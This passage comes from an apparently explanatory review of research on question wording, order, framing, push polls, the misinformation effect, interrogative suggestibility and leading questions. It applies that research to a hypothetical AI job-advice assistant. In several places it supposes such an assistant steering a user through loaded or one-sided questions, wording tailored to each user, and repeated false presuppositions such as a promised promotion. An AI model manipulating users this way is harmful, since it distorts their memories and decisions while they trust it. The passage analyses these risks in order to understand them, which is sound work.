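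The order of the answers matters too. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* analyzed 548 Gallup telephone experiments in which people chose between two answers. Where order had an effect, people mostly favored the answer they heard last. This happened most when the question or the answers were hard to understand, and when many other questions had come before. The effect may differ for people reading a chatbot's message, because they can look back at the first answer.

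### Asking something else first

In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the question about Russia reminds people to be even-handed, so someone who wants Russia to let American reporters in will find it awkward to keep Russian reporters out.

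When Many Labs repeated this experiment, the combined data showed a clear effect. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the individual samples, but these were small for this purpose, averaging about 176 people. The differences between samples were no larger than chance would explain.

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated two other order experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. The first was about whether businesses and labor unions should be free to spend money on election campaigns. In 1947, support for letting unions do so fell from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first, and support for letting businesses do so rose by about ten points when the question about unions came first. In the United States in 2014, both changes were between five and six points. In samples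 where people favored the two groups equally, the order made no difference. This fits the even-handedness explanation, since those people had no favorite to correct for.

The second experiment asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans said yes when this question came first, but 48.1% did when it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby was likely to have a serious defect. More recent American samples showed drops of 10.2 and 5.5 points, the second only marginally significant. In two German samples the drop was over 20 points. The order hardly changed answers to the birth defect question.

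One explanation is contrast, in which a strong reason makes the next one look weaker. In the job dialogue, an assistant might first ask, "Would you move if they doubled your salary?" The actual 10% raise would then sound small. But Stark and colleagues also found the effect in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people considered both reasons equally good and contrast shouldn't matter. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, added two more types of order effect, additive and subtractive. There is still no single rule for predicting how an earlier question will affect answers to a later one.

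### Describing the same outcomes differently

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem describes the same options in two ways. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs to fight it. Some participants read that the first program will save 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first program. In both versions, each program saves 200 people on average.

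*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* recounts that in the original study, 72% of participants chose the certain program when the description was about lives saved. When it was about deaths, 22% chose the certain program and 78% chose the gamble.

Later studies found a smaller but very consistent effect. *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% when they read about deaths. On a second platform, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1% among people who passed an initial screening. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the effect at about *d* = 0.60 (a standard measure of the difference between two averages), the same as in Many Labs. It also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries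 that found *h* = 0.612 (a similar measure for proportions), about the size of a drop from 65% to 35%. This would make the typical gap about 30 points instead of the original 50.

David Mandel objected that the effect is a quirk of language, as the research blog Data Colada explains. In the original wording, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers everyone. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect persists when the descriptions leave nothing out, so missing information is not the whole explanation.

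### What changes when the answer changes

These experiments show that people gave different answers. There are at least three possible reasons, and they matter differently for persuasion.

People may have answered differently because they understood the question differently. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are not exact synonyms, and someone could consistently want to help the poor while thinking the existing programs are bad. In the abortion experiment, people who had just been asked about birth defects may have assumed that the next question was about women with other reasons for an abortion. But when George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. This is some evidence against that explanation of the abortion results, though people may not report everything they assumed.

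People may instead have understood the question the same way in both versions but thought of different considerations, as in Zaller and Feldman's model. Smith's results on taxes suggest that this happened with welfare. It is also the natural explanation for the answers about reporters, because that question means the same thing when a question about Russia comes first.

The third possibility, a change of attitude, is the hardest to establish. Holleman's experiments are evidence against it for "forbid" and "allow". For the disease problem, it makes little sense to speak of an existing attitude, since nobody has a view on the two programs before reading about them. The description helps to create the preference. That should worry anyone who uses an assistant for decisions that are new to them, because they may base their decision on the first description they read.

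A single split-ballot survey records each person's answer only once, so it can't show how long an effect lasts. To find out whether attitudes had changed, researchers would need to ask both halves of the sample the same neutral question some weeks later. Zaller and Feldman set out to explain why people's answers are unstable, and that instability suggests that one question's influence would usually fade. But this evidence is indirect, and a choice someone makes on the same day can remain in effect after the influence has faded.

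### Who is most affected

The evidence is mixed on whether wording and order affect only people who know little. Hill and Roberts found the largest effects among younger people, those with the least education, and people who were either very conservative or very liberal. The Gallup experiments on answer order also found that hard questions caused the most trouble for the least educated. For question order, Stark and colleagues ran 44 tests of whether education mattered in the experiment on campaign money and 56 in the one on abortion. Two of the first set and three of the second were significant, about what chance would produce. When they pooled the samples, more educated people were slightly less affected in the abortion experiment.

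How settled a person's opinion is may matter more than their education. YouGov's arguments about human rights shifted answers by 13 to 18 points, while its changes to the question about Ukraine, on which people had firmer views, shifted them by at most seven. This comparison is only suggestive, because YouGov changed different things in the two experiments.

### Hearing the other side

Most of these experiments give each person only one framing of the issue. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that in real politics people hear competing framings, which lets them rely on values they already hold. Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that this depends on how strong the competing framings are, since a strong framing can outweigh a weak one.

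Pollsters sometimes ask for an opinion, then present an argument against it and ask whether the person still holds it. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) reports that in past studies, a third to a half of people typically switched. A single counterargument can therefore change many answers, which could help undo the effects of one-sided questioning. But an assistant could also sway many people by challenging only answers on one side. Some of the people who switched may simply have taken the follow-up as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

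In a private conversation, no opponent presents the other frame, so the user of the job assistant would have to think of the case for leaving on her own or ask for it.

### Push polls

A push poll uses the form of a survey to spread claims. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) says these calls are telemarketing meant to persuade large numbers of voters, not surveys that measure what they think. Among the warning signs it lists, the caller asks only a few questions, all about one candidate or issue, and describes it in uniformly negative (or sometimes uniformly positive) terms. The organization behind the call also gives no name or a false one, and it may call many thousands of people without drawing a random sample.

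Campaigns also run genuine surveys to test which attacks would work, and their questions can sound as harsh as a push poll's. These surveys normally interview a random sample of 400 to 1,500 people, ask more questions than push polls do, cover more than one candidate or both sides of an issue, and collect details such as age and education. AAPOR says there will be exceptions, and it holds them to the same ethical standards as any other poll, including on false or misleading statements.

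AAPOR objects to push polls, whether or not they win votes, because they abuse people's willingness to help with research and make the public less willing to answer real surveys. The closest evidence on their persuasive effect is Mattavelli and colleagues' work on claims phrased as questions. It makes it plausible that a push poll can spread a rumor, but it gives no estimate of votes changed.

Some of AAPOR's signs would be useless for a chatbot, because every popular assistant talks to many thousands of people without randomly sampling them. Uniformly negative questions about a single option, like the five in the job dialogue, are a better sign.

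### From questionnaires to chatbots

Schaeffer and Presser (2003) reviewed research on survey questions and argued that it also helps explain other interviews and social interaction. Much of it should also apply to chatbots. An assistant can add a reason to a question, offer only two of five possible answers, or ask about the strongest risk first, and the user can't know how she would have answered another version.

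Pollsters normally have to use one wording for everybody, but a chatbot can tailor its wording to what each user has already told it. Silber and colleagues found that "freedom" swayed people only in countries that prized it. If the same is true of individuals, an assistant could sway one user with "freedom" and another with "security". In that case, a word's average effect in a survey may understate the effect of words chosen for each user. Tailoring could also hide the effect. If the assistant pushed half its users towards leaving their jobs and half towards staying, the overall percentages might not change.

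Stark and colleagues found that changing the order of questions shifted the level of support but left the ranking of countries almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the two orders. Similarly, if an assistant's questions made all its users more cautious, comparing young users with old ones, or Americans with Germans, might not reveal the shift.

The sizes of the effects are much harder to carry over to conversations with an AI assistant. Survey respondents mostly answer once, about policies they may not have thought about, and their answers have no consequences for them. The user who is thinking of changing jobs knows a lot about her own life and will have to live with the decision, which should make her harder to sway. She can also ask the assistant what it means or why it wants to know. But she may answer twenty questions instead of one, and she came for help deciding,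 which could make her easier to sway. A 13-point shift in answers about a human rights treaty therefore can't be used to estimate how many people an assistant's questions would lead to turn down a job.

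## Research on memory and suggestibility under questioning

An opinion question has no correct answer, so the survey experiments could show that wording changed people's answers but not whether it made them wrong. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses can check accuracy because they show people a filmed event and know what was in it. They can also question the same people a week later to see whether a leading question also affects their later answers.

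### Smashed cars and broken glass

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and then answered questions about it, including "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Nine students got that wording, and the other four groups of nine got "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted" in place of "hit".

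Fifty years later, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg asked 400 Americans how fast the cars would be going if a friend described an accident with each of these verbs (*When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, 2024). The table shows both sets of averages, in miles per hour.

| Verb | Estimate after watching the films (1974) | Speed the verb implied (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed into | 40.8 | 60.9 |
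| Collided with | 39.3 | 49.8 |
| Bumped into | 38.1 | 18.7 |
| Hit | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Contacted | 31.8 | 20.7 |

"Smashed" produced the highest speed estimates, as expected. But "bumped" produced higher estimates than "hit", although later participants thought it implied less than half the speed that "hit" did. "Bumped" may have sounded more violent in 1974, or nine students per verb may have been too few to get the order right.

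The students were poor at judging the cars' speeds. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. On average, the students estimated 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes. Someone who can't tell 20 mph from 40 may use any hint in the question, without remembering the crash any differently.

Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, fifty answered the "hit" question, and fifty were not asked about speed. The average estimates were 10.46 mph for "smashed" and 8.00 mph for "hit". A week later, all the students answered ten new questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

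Among students who had given similar speed estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely to report broken glass, so the verb apparently did more than raise the estimate. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge into one memory, and that people then can't tell which details came from which source. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said there had been no broken glass.

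The psychologist Rolf Zwaan is preparing a replication in about 20 languages. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, he writes that Loftus recently recalled that the students may have heard glass breaking. All three groups watched the same film, so the sound alone can't explain the difference between them. But a real sound would change what the experiment shows, because "smashed" might have helped students interpret what they heard instead of making them invent the glass.

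### A barn, a school bus and twelve demonstrators

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested whether a question can add something that did not happen, rather than exaggerate something that did, as "smashed" does. The paper first describes an experiment by Loftus and Guido Zanni, in which 100 students watched a film of an accident. Half of them answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half answered the same questions with "the" in place of "a". "The" presupposes that there was a broken headlight. Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing an object, whether or not it had been in the film.

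In that experiment, the presupposition affected the answer to the question that contained it. Loftus then tested whether a presupposition could also affect the answer to a different question a week later. In one experiment, 150 students watched a video of a car accident and estimated the speed of a white sports car on a country road. For half of them, the question included the phrase "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group (about 13 students) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the others (about 2).

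In another experiment, students watched a video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class. A questionnaire then asked half of them whether the leader of the "four demonstrators" was male, and the other half about the leader of the "twelve". A week later, the first group remembered an average of 6.40 demonstrators and the second 8.85. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from the question, and the difference remained after Loftus excluded those students (6.67 against 8.50).

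Just reading the word "barn" may be enough to make a barn seem familiar later. To test this, Loftus showed 150 students a film, shot from inside a car, that ended in a collision with a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that assumed these things were in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group got only the 40 filler questions that the other groups also answered. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions.

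| First questionnaire | False "yes" answers a week later |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the five things | 8.4% |
| Asked directly about them | 15.6% |
| Presupposed them | 29.2% |

Questions that presupposed something led to roughly twice as many false reports as questions that asked about it directly. Although the direct questions were neutral by any ordinary standard, students who had read them also made more mistakes than those who had not. In the job dialogue, asking "Did your manager ever promise you a promotion?" would probably be safer than asking about "the promotion your manager promised", but it might still make a promise seem more familiar a week later.

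Loftus also describes an unpublished study of 40 people who thought they were taking part in market research on headaches. Those asked whether they got headaches "frequently, and, if so, how often" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked the same question with "occasionally" instead of "frequently" reported 0.7. The averages differed threefold even though people have far more information about their own headaches than about a car in a short film. Nobody knew how many headaches the participants really had, so either group might have been closer to the truth.

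### How well the results have held up

The effect of "smashed" on speed estimates has a poor replication record. Holmes and colleagues cite three studies that failed to find it, published in 1978, 1988 and 2021. Two others found it only under some conditions, such as when the setting of the accident was unfamiliar. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records a failed 2017 replication that adapted the experiment to a collision in sport.

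Loftus and Palmer's students wrote an account of the accident before estimating the speed. Holmes and colleagues noticed that the earlier replications had left out this step, and restored it for some of their 1,204 participants. The verb had no significant overall effect, with or without the written account, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted".

The verb did seem to influence some people, particularly those who wrote shorter accounts and those who thought the two verbs differed only a little in severity. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a detailed memory protects people from suggestion, and that people discount a word that clearly doesn't fit what they saw. On this view, a slightly slanted question might sway people more than a heavily slanted one. These analyses were exploratory, though, and people who wrote more may simply have paid more attention to the video.

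None of this counts directly against the broken-glass result, because Holmes and colleagues did not bring people back a week later to ask about glass. The broader phenomenon, which psychologists call the misinformation effect, is also much better established than the effect of that one verb. It occurs when false details that a person encounters after an event, often in a question, distort their report of it.

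*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants in total. The average effect was *g* = 0.735 (*g* is on much the same scale as the *d* in the framing studies). If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person is therefore less accurate than about 77% of people who were not misled.

The standard deviation of the effects was about 0.83, larger than the average effect of 0.735, which makes the average a poor guide to any particular situation. Many of the studies also presented the false details in a narrative or another witness's statement instead of a question, so the average is not an estimate of the effect of a leading question.

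Dodd and Bradshaw independently tested the effect of false presuppositions in questions. Two days after reading questions that presupposed four things that weren't in the slides, students reported having seen an average of 0.94 of them, compared with 0.43 for students who had read neutral questions. The pattern is similar to that in Loftus's experiments, where a presupposition misled a substantial minority.

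### Did the memory change, or only the answer?

Loftus took these results as evidence that questions can alter a memory. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the original memory might be intact. Some people might never have noticed the detail and might have used the suggestion to fill the gap. Others might have remembered what they saw but assumed that the experimenter knew better.

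McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments used slides of a repairman stealing from an office. Suppose the repairman has a hammer, and some participants then read that it was a screwdriver. In the usual memory test, participants choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. In the modified test, they choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody has mentioned.

An invented example shows the reason for the change. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 40 in each remember the hammer. In the group that was not misled, the other 60 guess and 30 are right, so the group scores 70. In the misled group, 40 of the 60 who missed the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 20 guess and 10 are right, so the group scores only 50, even though nobody has lost a memory.

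If the choice is between a hammer and a wrench, remembering the screwdriver doesn't help anyone choose. All 60 people who missed the hammer have to guess, and both groups score 70. A lower score in the misled group would therefore suggest that the false detail had damaged real memories. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no such difference.

In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied that this "no impairment" hypothesis was plausible but questioned whether the modified test was sensitive enough. To illustrate the problem using the same numbers, suppose the suggestion erased the memory of the hammer for 10 of the 40 people who had it, leaving them with the screwdriver instead.

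| Test | Not misled | Misled, no memories lost | Misled, 10 memories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer or screwdriver? | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Hammer or wrench? | 70 | 70 | 65 |

Half of the people who lost the memory would guess right on the modified test, so ten lost memories would lower the score by only five points. The test also can't identify people who sincerely believe they saw a screwdriver, because a screwdriver isn't one of the choices. These people have formed a false memory, whether or not they still have the true one.

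Loftus and five other psychologists returned to the question in *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren et al., 2026). Participants watched a car accident made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and, in a second session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which were wrong about a traffic sign. Those who had been misled picked the correct sign less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers instead of two, and had participants bet points based on their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered instead of what they thought the experimenter wanted. The effect was smaller but did not disappear.

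Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading material before the original event in their third experiment, and the effect disappeared. They think this favors theories in which later information overwrites an earlier memory or blocks access to it, but add that the change of order might itself explain the result.

Blank and Launay's *A meta-analysis of post-warning studies* combined 25 studies that gave people misinformation and later warned them that they had received it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports that such warnings cut the misinformation effect by nearly half on average, though in some studies they did nothing and in others they removed it entirely. Someone who gives the right answer after a warning may have kept the original memory, or may have rejected the suggestion and guessed.

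So both sides were partly right, because some people who report a false detail are filling a gap or deferring to the source, while others seem unable to recover what they saw. A user who mentions a promised promotion only because an AI assistant did could drop the idea once she realizes the assistant had no grounds for it. But a user who now remembers the promise would also repeat it to her family and have no reason to suspect the assistant.

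### Suggestibility under pressure

In these experiments, people usually fill in a questionnaire and nobody comments on their answers. In a police interview, the interviewer may doubt what the witness says and ask again. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson studied interrogative suggestibility, which is how readily a person accepts suggestions during formal questioning and changes answers under pressure.

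In a model that Gudjonsson published with Noel Clark in 1986, a person who hears a leading question has to decide how to deal with it. Three conditions make it more likely that she will accept the suggestion:

- **Uncertainty:** she doesn't know the right answer.
- **Trust:** she believes the interviewer is sincere and has no wish to trick her.
- **Expectation:** she thinks she ought to know the answer, so "I don't know" feels like a failure.

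An uncertain person may reject a suggestion if she is suspicious, or say she doesn't know if she is comfortable with not knowing. Criticism can make a person more suggestible by making her doubt answers she was sure of, although it makes some people more careful. Gudjonsson distinguishes suggestibility from compliance, in which a person goes along with something she privately thinks is false. An interviewer who hears only "yes" can't tell which has happened.

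The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures both parts of the definition, accepting suggestions and changing answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. The examiner reads out a short story about a crime.
2. The person recalls as much of it as she can, usually once immediately and again after a delay of about 50 minutes.
3. The examiner asks 20 questions about the story. Five are neutral and 15 suggest an answer that the story doesn't support. If the story never gave the color of a van, for example, a question might ask whether it was blue or green.
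4. The examiner tells her firmly that she has made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate. The examiner says this however well she did.
5. The examiner asks all 20 questions again.

"Yield" is the number of suggestions she accepts in the first round, from 0 to 15. "Shift" is the number of answers she clearly changes in the second round, from 0 to 20, including answers to the neutral questions. The two add up to a total score out of 35.

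Suppose a woman accepts 6 of the 15 suggestions in the first round, so her yield is 6. After the criticism, she accepts three suggestions she had rejected, rejects one she had accepted, and changes her answer to one neutral question. She now accepts 8 suggestions (6 + 3 − 1), and her five changed answers give her a shift of 5 and a total of 11. Her brother also has a yield of 6 but keeps all his answers, so his shift is 0. The siblings are equally open to leading questions, but only she changes her answers when told she is wrong.

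In the job dialogue, loaded questions would test the user's yield, and asking "Are you sure?" whenever she sounds hopeful would test her shift. Chatbots rarely tell users they are wrong, but a shift may not require open criticism. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) notes that children sometimes change their answers on reasoning tests just because an adult asks again.

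Expert witnesses have used scores on the scale to argue that a person was, or was not, likely to have been suggestible in the situation that led to a court case. Loftus and colleagues doubt that the scale can support this, because people who are easily misled on one memory task are not much more likely to be misled on others. For example, people who accepted misinformation about a video were not particularly prone to false memories of word lists or imagined events. A high score on questions about a fictional crime would therefore be weak evidence that an AI assistant could steer the same person's choice of job.

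### What happens in interviews with children

Children who may have been abused are often the only witnesses, so the wording of an interviewer's questions is especially important. Adults also teach children to answer whatever they are asked. Brown and colleagues describe earlier research in which children, to please the adult, answered questions they recognized as nonsense, such as "Is red heavier than yellow?"

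Interviewers of children distinguish between several kinds of prompt. An invitation asks for a free account ("Tell me everything that happened"), and a cued invitation asks for more about something the child has mentioned. A directive question asks who, what, where or when. Option-posing questions and suggestive (leading) questions are narrower still.

*Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* (Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt, 2018) compared prompts that ask children to recall something with prompts that ask them to confirm or choose something. The researchers filmed 59 children, 27 of them autistic, during about 45 minutes of games, stories and pictures, so that they could check what the children said in interviews two weeks and two months later. The recall prompts produced more detailed and more accurate answers. The autistic children gave fewer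 details in answer to invitations and directive questions, but were just as accurate as the others. Neither detail nor accuracy declined between the two interviews.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the wording itself. Interviewers tend to begin with invitations, when children report what they remember best, and use narrower questions to ask about the rest. Part of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from asking about details that are harder to remember. A fairer test would randomly assign children to one type of question or the other and ask them all about the same detail, much as Loftus did with the school bus.

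A more basic problem with studies of real investigations is that usually nobody knows what happened. There is rarely a recording of the event, the suspect may deny everything, and a confession or conviction may itself depend on what the child said in the interview. Researchers therefore count things they can observe, such as the details a child gives or the times the child contradicts an earlier answer. If a child says both that a door was open and that it was shut, at least one answer is wrong. But a consistent, detailed account can also be false, especially if the child has absorbed an interviewer's suggestions.

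The best-studied attempt to improve these interviews is a protocol from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). It gives interviewers a script that relies on invitations and leaves option-posing questions until late in the interview. In a 2007 review, Michael Lamb and colleagues reported that interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open-ended questions and about half as many option-posing and suggestive questions as interviewers who didn't use it in comparable cases. This is solid evidence that a protocol can change interviewers' behavior. The evidence that children's accounts became more accurate is indirect and comes mostly from staged events like the one Almeida and colleagues used.

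A later revision asks interviewers to be more supportive, for example by responding to a child's feelings without suggesting an answer. According to Almeida and colleagues, suspected victims interviewed this way were less reluctant to talk, and less reluctant children gave more relevant details. In their own study, support helped in the first interview but not in the second. An interviewer can therefore be warm without leading the child toward any answer.

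The protocol also tells children that they may say "I don't know" and should correct the interviewer's mistakes. These rules are meant to counter the expectation, in Gudjonsson and Clark's model, that a person ought to know the answer. Brown and colleagues taught such rules to 99 children, some of whom had intellectual disabilities, and then interviewed them about a staged event. Many children could follow the rules in practice examples but seldom used them in the interview. Those who did use them resisted suggestive questions better, even when the analysis accounted for developmental level, though they may have been more confident to begin with. A chatbot that opens with "Feel free to correct me" may likewise get few corrections, particularly from children.

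### From remembered facts to decisions

Most of this research tests memory for details that people had little reason to notice, such as a barn beside a road, in films that meant nothing to them. It is unclear whether questions can distort only trivial details like these. In 1979, Loftus found that people resisted blatantly false information, which seemed to support such a limit, but O'Donnell and Chan failed to replicate that finding, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

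Researchers have also persuaded people that entire events happened to them. In the best-known study, about a quarter of participants came to remember all or part of a made-up childhood event, being lost in a shopping mall. A later analysis pooled eight studies and found a rate of around 30%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a memory. One study reported that 70% of participants developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers, but other researchers recoded the data and found false memories in 26% and false beliefs in another 43%. These experiments are also a poor guide to the effect of leading questions, because participants typically heard over several interviews that their own relatives had described the event, which is a much stronger form of suggestion than a presupposition in a question.

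However, even false memories of important events concern matters of fact. A user of the job assistant can be wrong about what her manager said last spring. But when she considers whether she values security more than adventure, there is no event to check her answer against, and the assistant can't plausibly know better than she does. The misinformation effect is therefore not direct evidence that leading questions would change a considered opinion of this kind.

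It could still affect her decision through the facts she bases it on. If she wrongly remembers that her manager promised her a promotion, she may sensibly decide to stay, with her values unchanged. Loftus and colleagues report that people accept misinformation more readily when the event is long past, and that three exposures during questioning mislead them more than one does. Both conditions could apply here, since people deciding whether to leave a job often think back over years, and an assistant could mention the same supposed promise in several questions.

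A chatbot would clearly meet one of Gudjonsson and Clark's conditions, trust, if the user regards it as well informed and on her side. In Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment, attributing the questions to the guilty driver's lawyer cut false reports from 0.94 items to 0.54, but a user who thinks the chatbot has no motive to mislead her has less reason to be on guard.

It would only partly meet the condition of uncertainty, since she knows her own salary and colleagues but may be unsure about old conversations or the software firm's finances.

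The expectation that she ought to know the answer is probably the weakest of the three. No detective is waiting for her reply, and she can look things up or close the window without offending anyone. But some questions create the expectation. "What is it about your current job that you'd miss most?" presupposes that she would miss something, and because it asks about her own feelings, admitting she has no answer may seem odd. She may come up with one on the spot and then treat it as a reason to stay.

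## Experiments on questions that change self-view, attitudes and choices

If an AI asks a user what she would miss about her job, she will probably think of something, but she would think of just as much if it asked what she dislikes. Psychologists have tested whether searching memory in this one-sided way changes how people see themselves, what they believe and what they do.

### Interviewing someone as an extravert

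Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, studied how people check a hunch about someone else. They gave each of 58 female psychology students a description of a typical extravert or a typical introvert and told her to find out whether it fitted a person she was about to interview. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. The list included 11 questions that people would normally ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Another 10 suited a known introvert, such as "What factors make it hard for you to really open up to people?" The other 5 were neutral.

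Women checking for extraversion chose more of the extravert questions, and women checking for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. In a follow-up, the experimenters told some participants that only 7 of the 30 women in the interviewee's sorority were extraverts, but this didn't change their choices. A $25 prize for the most informative set of questions didn't help either. Only two of the 30 women competing for it chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

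The list itself may explain some of this. It had few questions like "Do you like parties?", which can tell an extravert from an introvert because an introvert can answer no. When people wrote their own questions in Yaacov Trope and colleagues' *The Questions Lay Interviewers Ask* (1984), they seldom wrote leading ones.

Evidence on how people answer one-sided questions is more relevant. In another of Snyder and Swann's experiments, 40 interviewers put their chosen questions to 40 other students. Twelve judges then heard parts of the answers, without the questions. They rated students whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted overall, and more confident, poised and energetic, than the other students. The difference in overall extraversion was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). It was also partly due to topic, since anyone describing how to liven up a party will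 sound livelier than someone describing shyness.

The students almost never objected to the questions, though they could have. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, went back to the 40 interviews and found that the students had accepted the assumption in the question 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait. Swann did once hear an introvert reject the assumption, answering the question about livening up parties with "I have never been to a party in my life."

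### What listeners conclude

Swann and colleagues then recorded interviews in which the same women answered six extravert questions and six introvert questions. They played parts of the recordings to male students, who rated each woman from 1 (very introverted) to 7 (very extraverted).

| What the students heard | Introvert questions | Extravert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
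| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Students who heard no recording gave an average rating of 4.40. Since each woman answered both sets, her personality can't explain the differences.

Students who heard only the questions could tell they were slanted, but judged the woman by them anyway. Students who also heard her answers thought the questions were less biased. It seems that once they had her own words to judge by, they stopped paying attention to the questions that had prompted them.

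In a second experiment, the researchers told half of the 198 students that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. For these students, the questions alone had no effect (4.12 for introvert questions and 4.10 for extravert ones). Swann and colleagues conclude that listeners normally assume an interviewer has grounds for asking. That may be right, but 59 of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl also said the interviewer knew nothing about the woman. The experiment used recordings of only one pair.

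The fishbowl made much less difference to students who also heard the answers. They still rated the woman 3.81 after introvert questions and 4.76 after extravert ones, although they knew the choice of questions was arbitrary. This suggests that disclosure may not work well as a remedy. If an assistant told a user that it had picked its five questions about risk at random, she would have less reason to think it had alarming information, but she would still have described five worries in her own words.

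### Believing one's own answers

The user in the job dialogue also hears her own answers. Russell Fazio, Edwin Effrein and Victoria Falender tested how answering questions affects the person who answers in *Self-Perceptions Following Social Interaction* (1981). People who had answered extravert questions described themselves as more extraverted than people who had answered introvert questions, and were more outgoing towards someone else. The change in behavior matters because it is hard to explain by how they understood a rating scale.

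Swann and Craig Hill found a similar shift in self-ratings after ten questions, but it disappeared within several days. Swann and colleagues speculated that people who face such questions repeatedly might change permanently. That is a reasonable worry about an assistant that someone talks to every day.

The questions in these studies presupposed a good deal, but Ziva Kunda and colleagues used much milder ones in *Directional Questions Direct Self-Conceptions* (1993). They asked some people whether they were happy with their social lives and others whether they were unhappy. Neither question assumes an answer, yet people asked whether they were unhappy went on to describe themselves as less happy. Kunda proposed that people test a possibility by looking for instances that fit it, so someone asked about unhappiness would remember a lonely weekend rather than a good dinner.

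In *Pre-Suasion* (2016), the psychologist Robert Cialdini reports that people who heard the "unhappy" version were 375% more likely to say they were unhappy. This relative increase is hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean a rise from 4% to 19% or from 20% to 95%.

If Kunda is right, the search should mislead only people who have memories of both kinds, much as Zaller and Feldman's model applies only to people with mixed feelings. Someone who is sure of the answer may not search at all. In *A Battle of Wills* (1984), Swann and Robin Ely gave interviewers false expectations about the people they would question. People who were certain about their own personalities resisted the leading questions. Those who were uncertain came to act as the interviewer expected, but only when the interviewer was confident in the expectation.

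Asking for too many examples can also backfire. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because the last few were hard to think of. An assistant that asked the user for a dozen risks of leaving might therefore reassure her.

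Researchers in several laboratories found that one-sided questions shift people's self-descriptions, and their agreement is the best reason to believe the effect is real. But most of the studies used small groups of North American students and were done long before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Swann and Hill's follow-up, the only one described here, found that the effect faded.

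### Arguing for a view

The question "Why does security matter so much to you?" attributes a view to the user and prompts her to defend it. In 1956, Bert King and Irving Janis found that students who improvised a speech for a position they had not held moved further towards it than students who read out a prepared script. People seem to be persuaded more by arguments they produce themselves, perhaps because they choose the ones they find convincing.

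*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports lasting change of this kind. In the first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. They then asked everyone to confirm their answers, and asked some participants to explain them too, including the altered ones.

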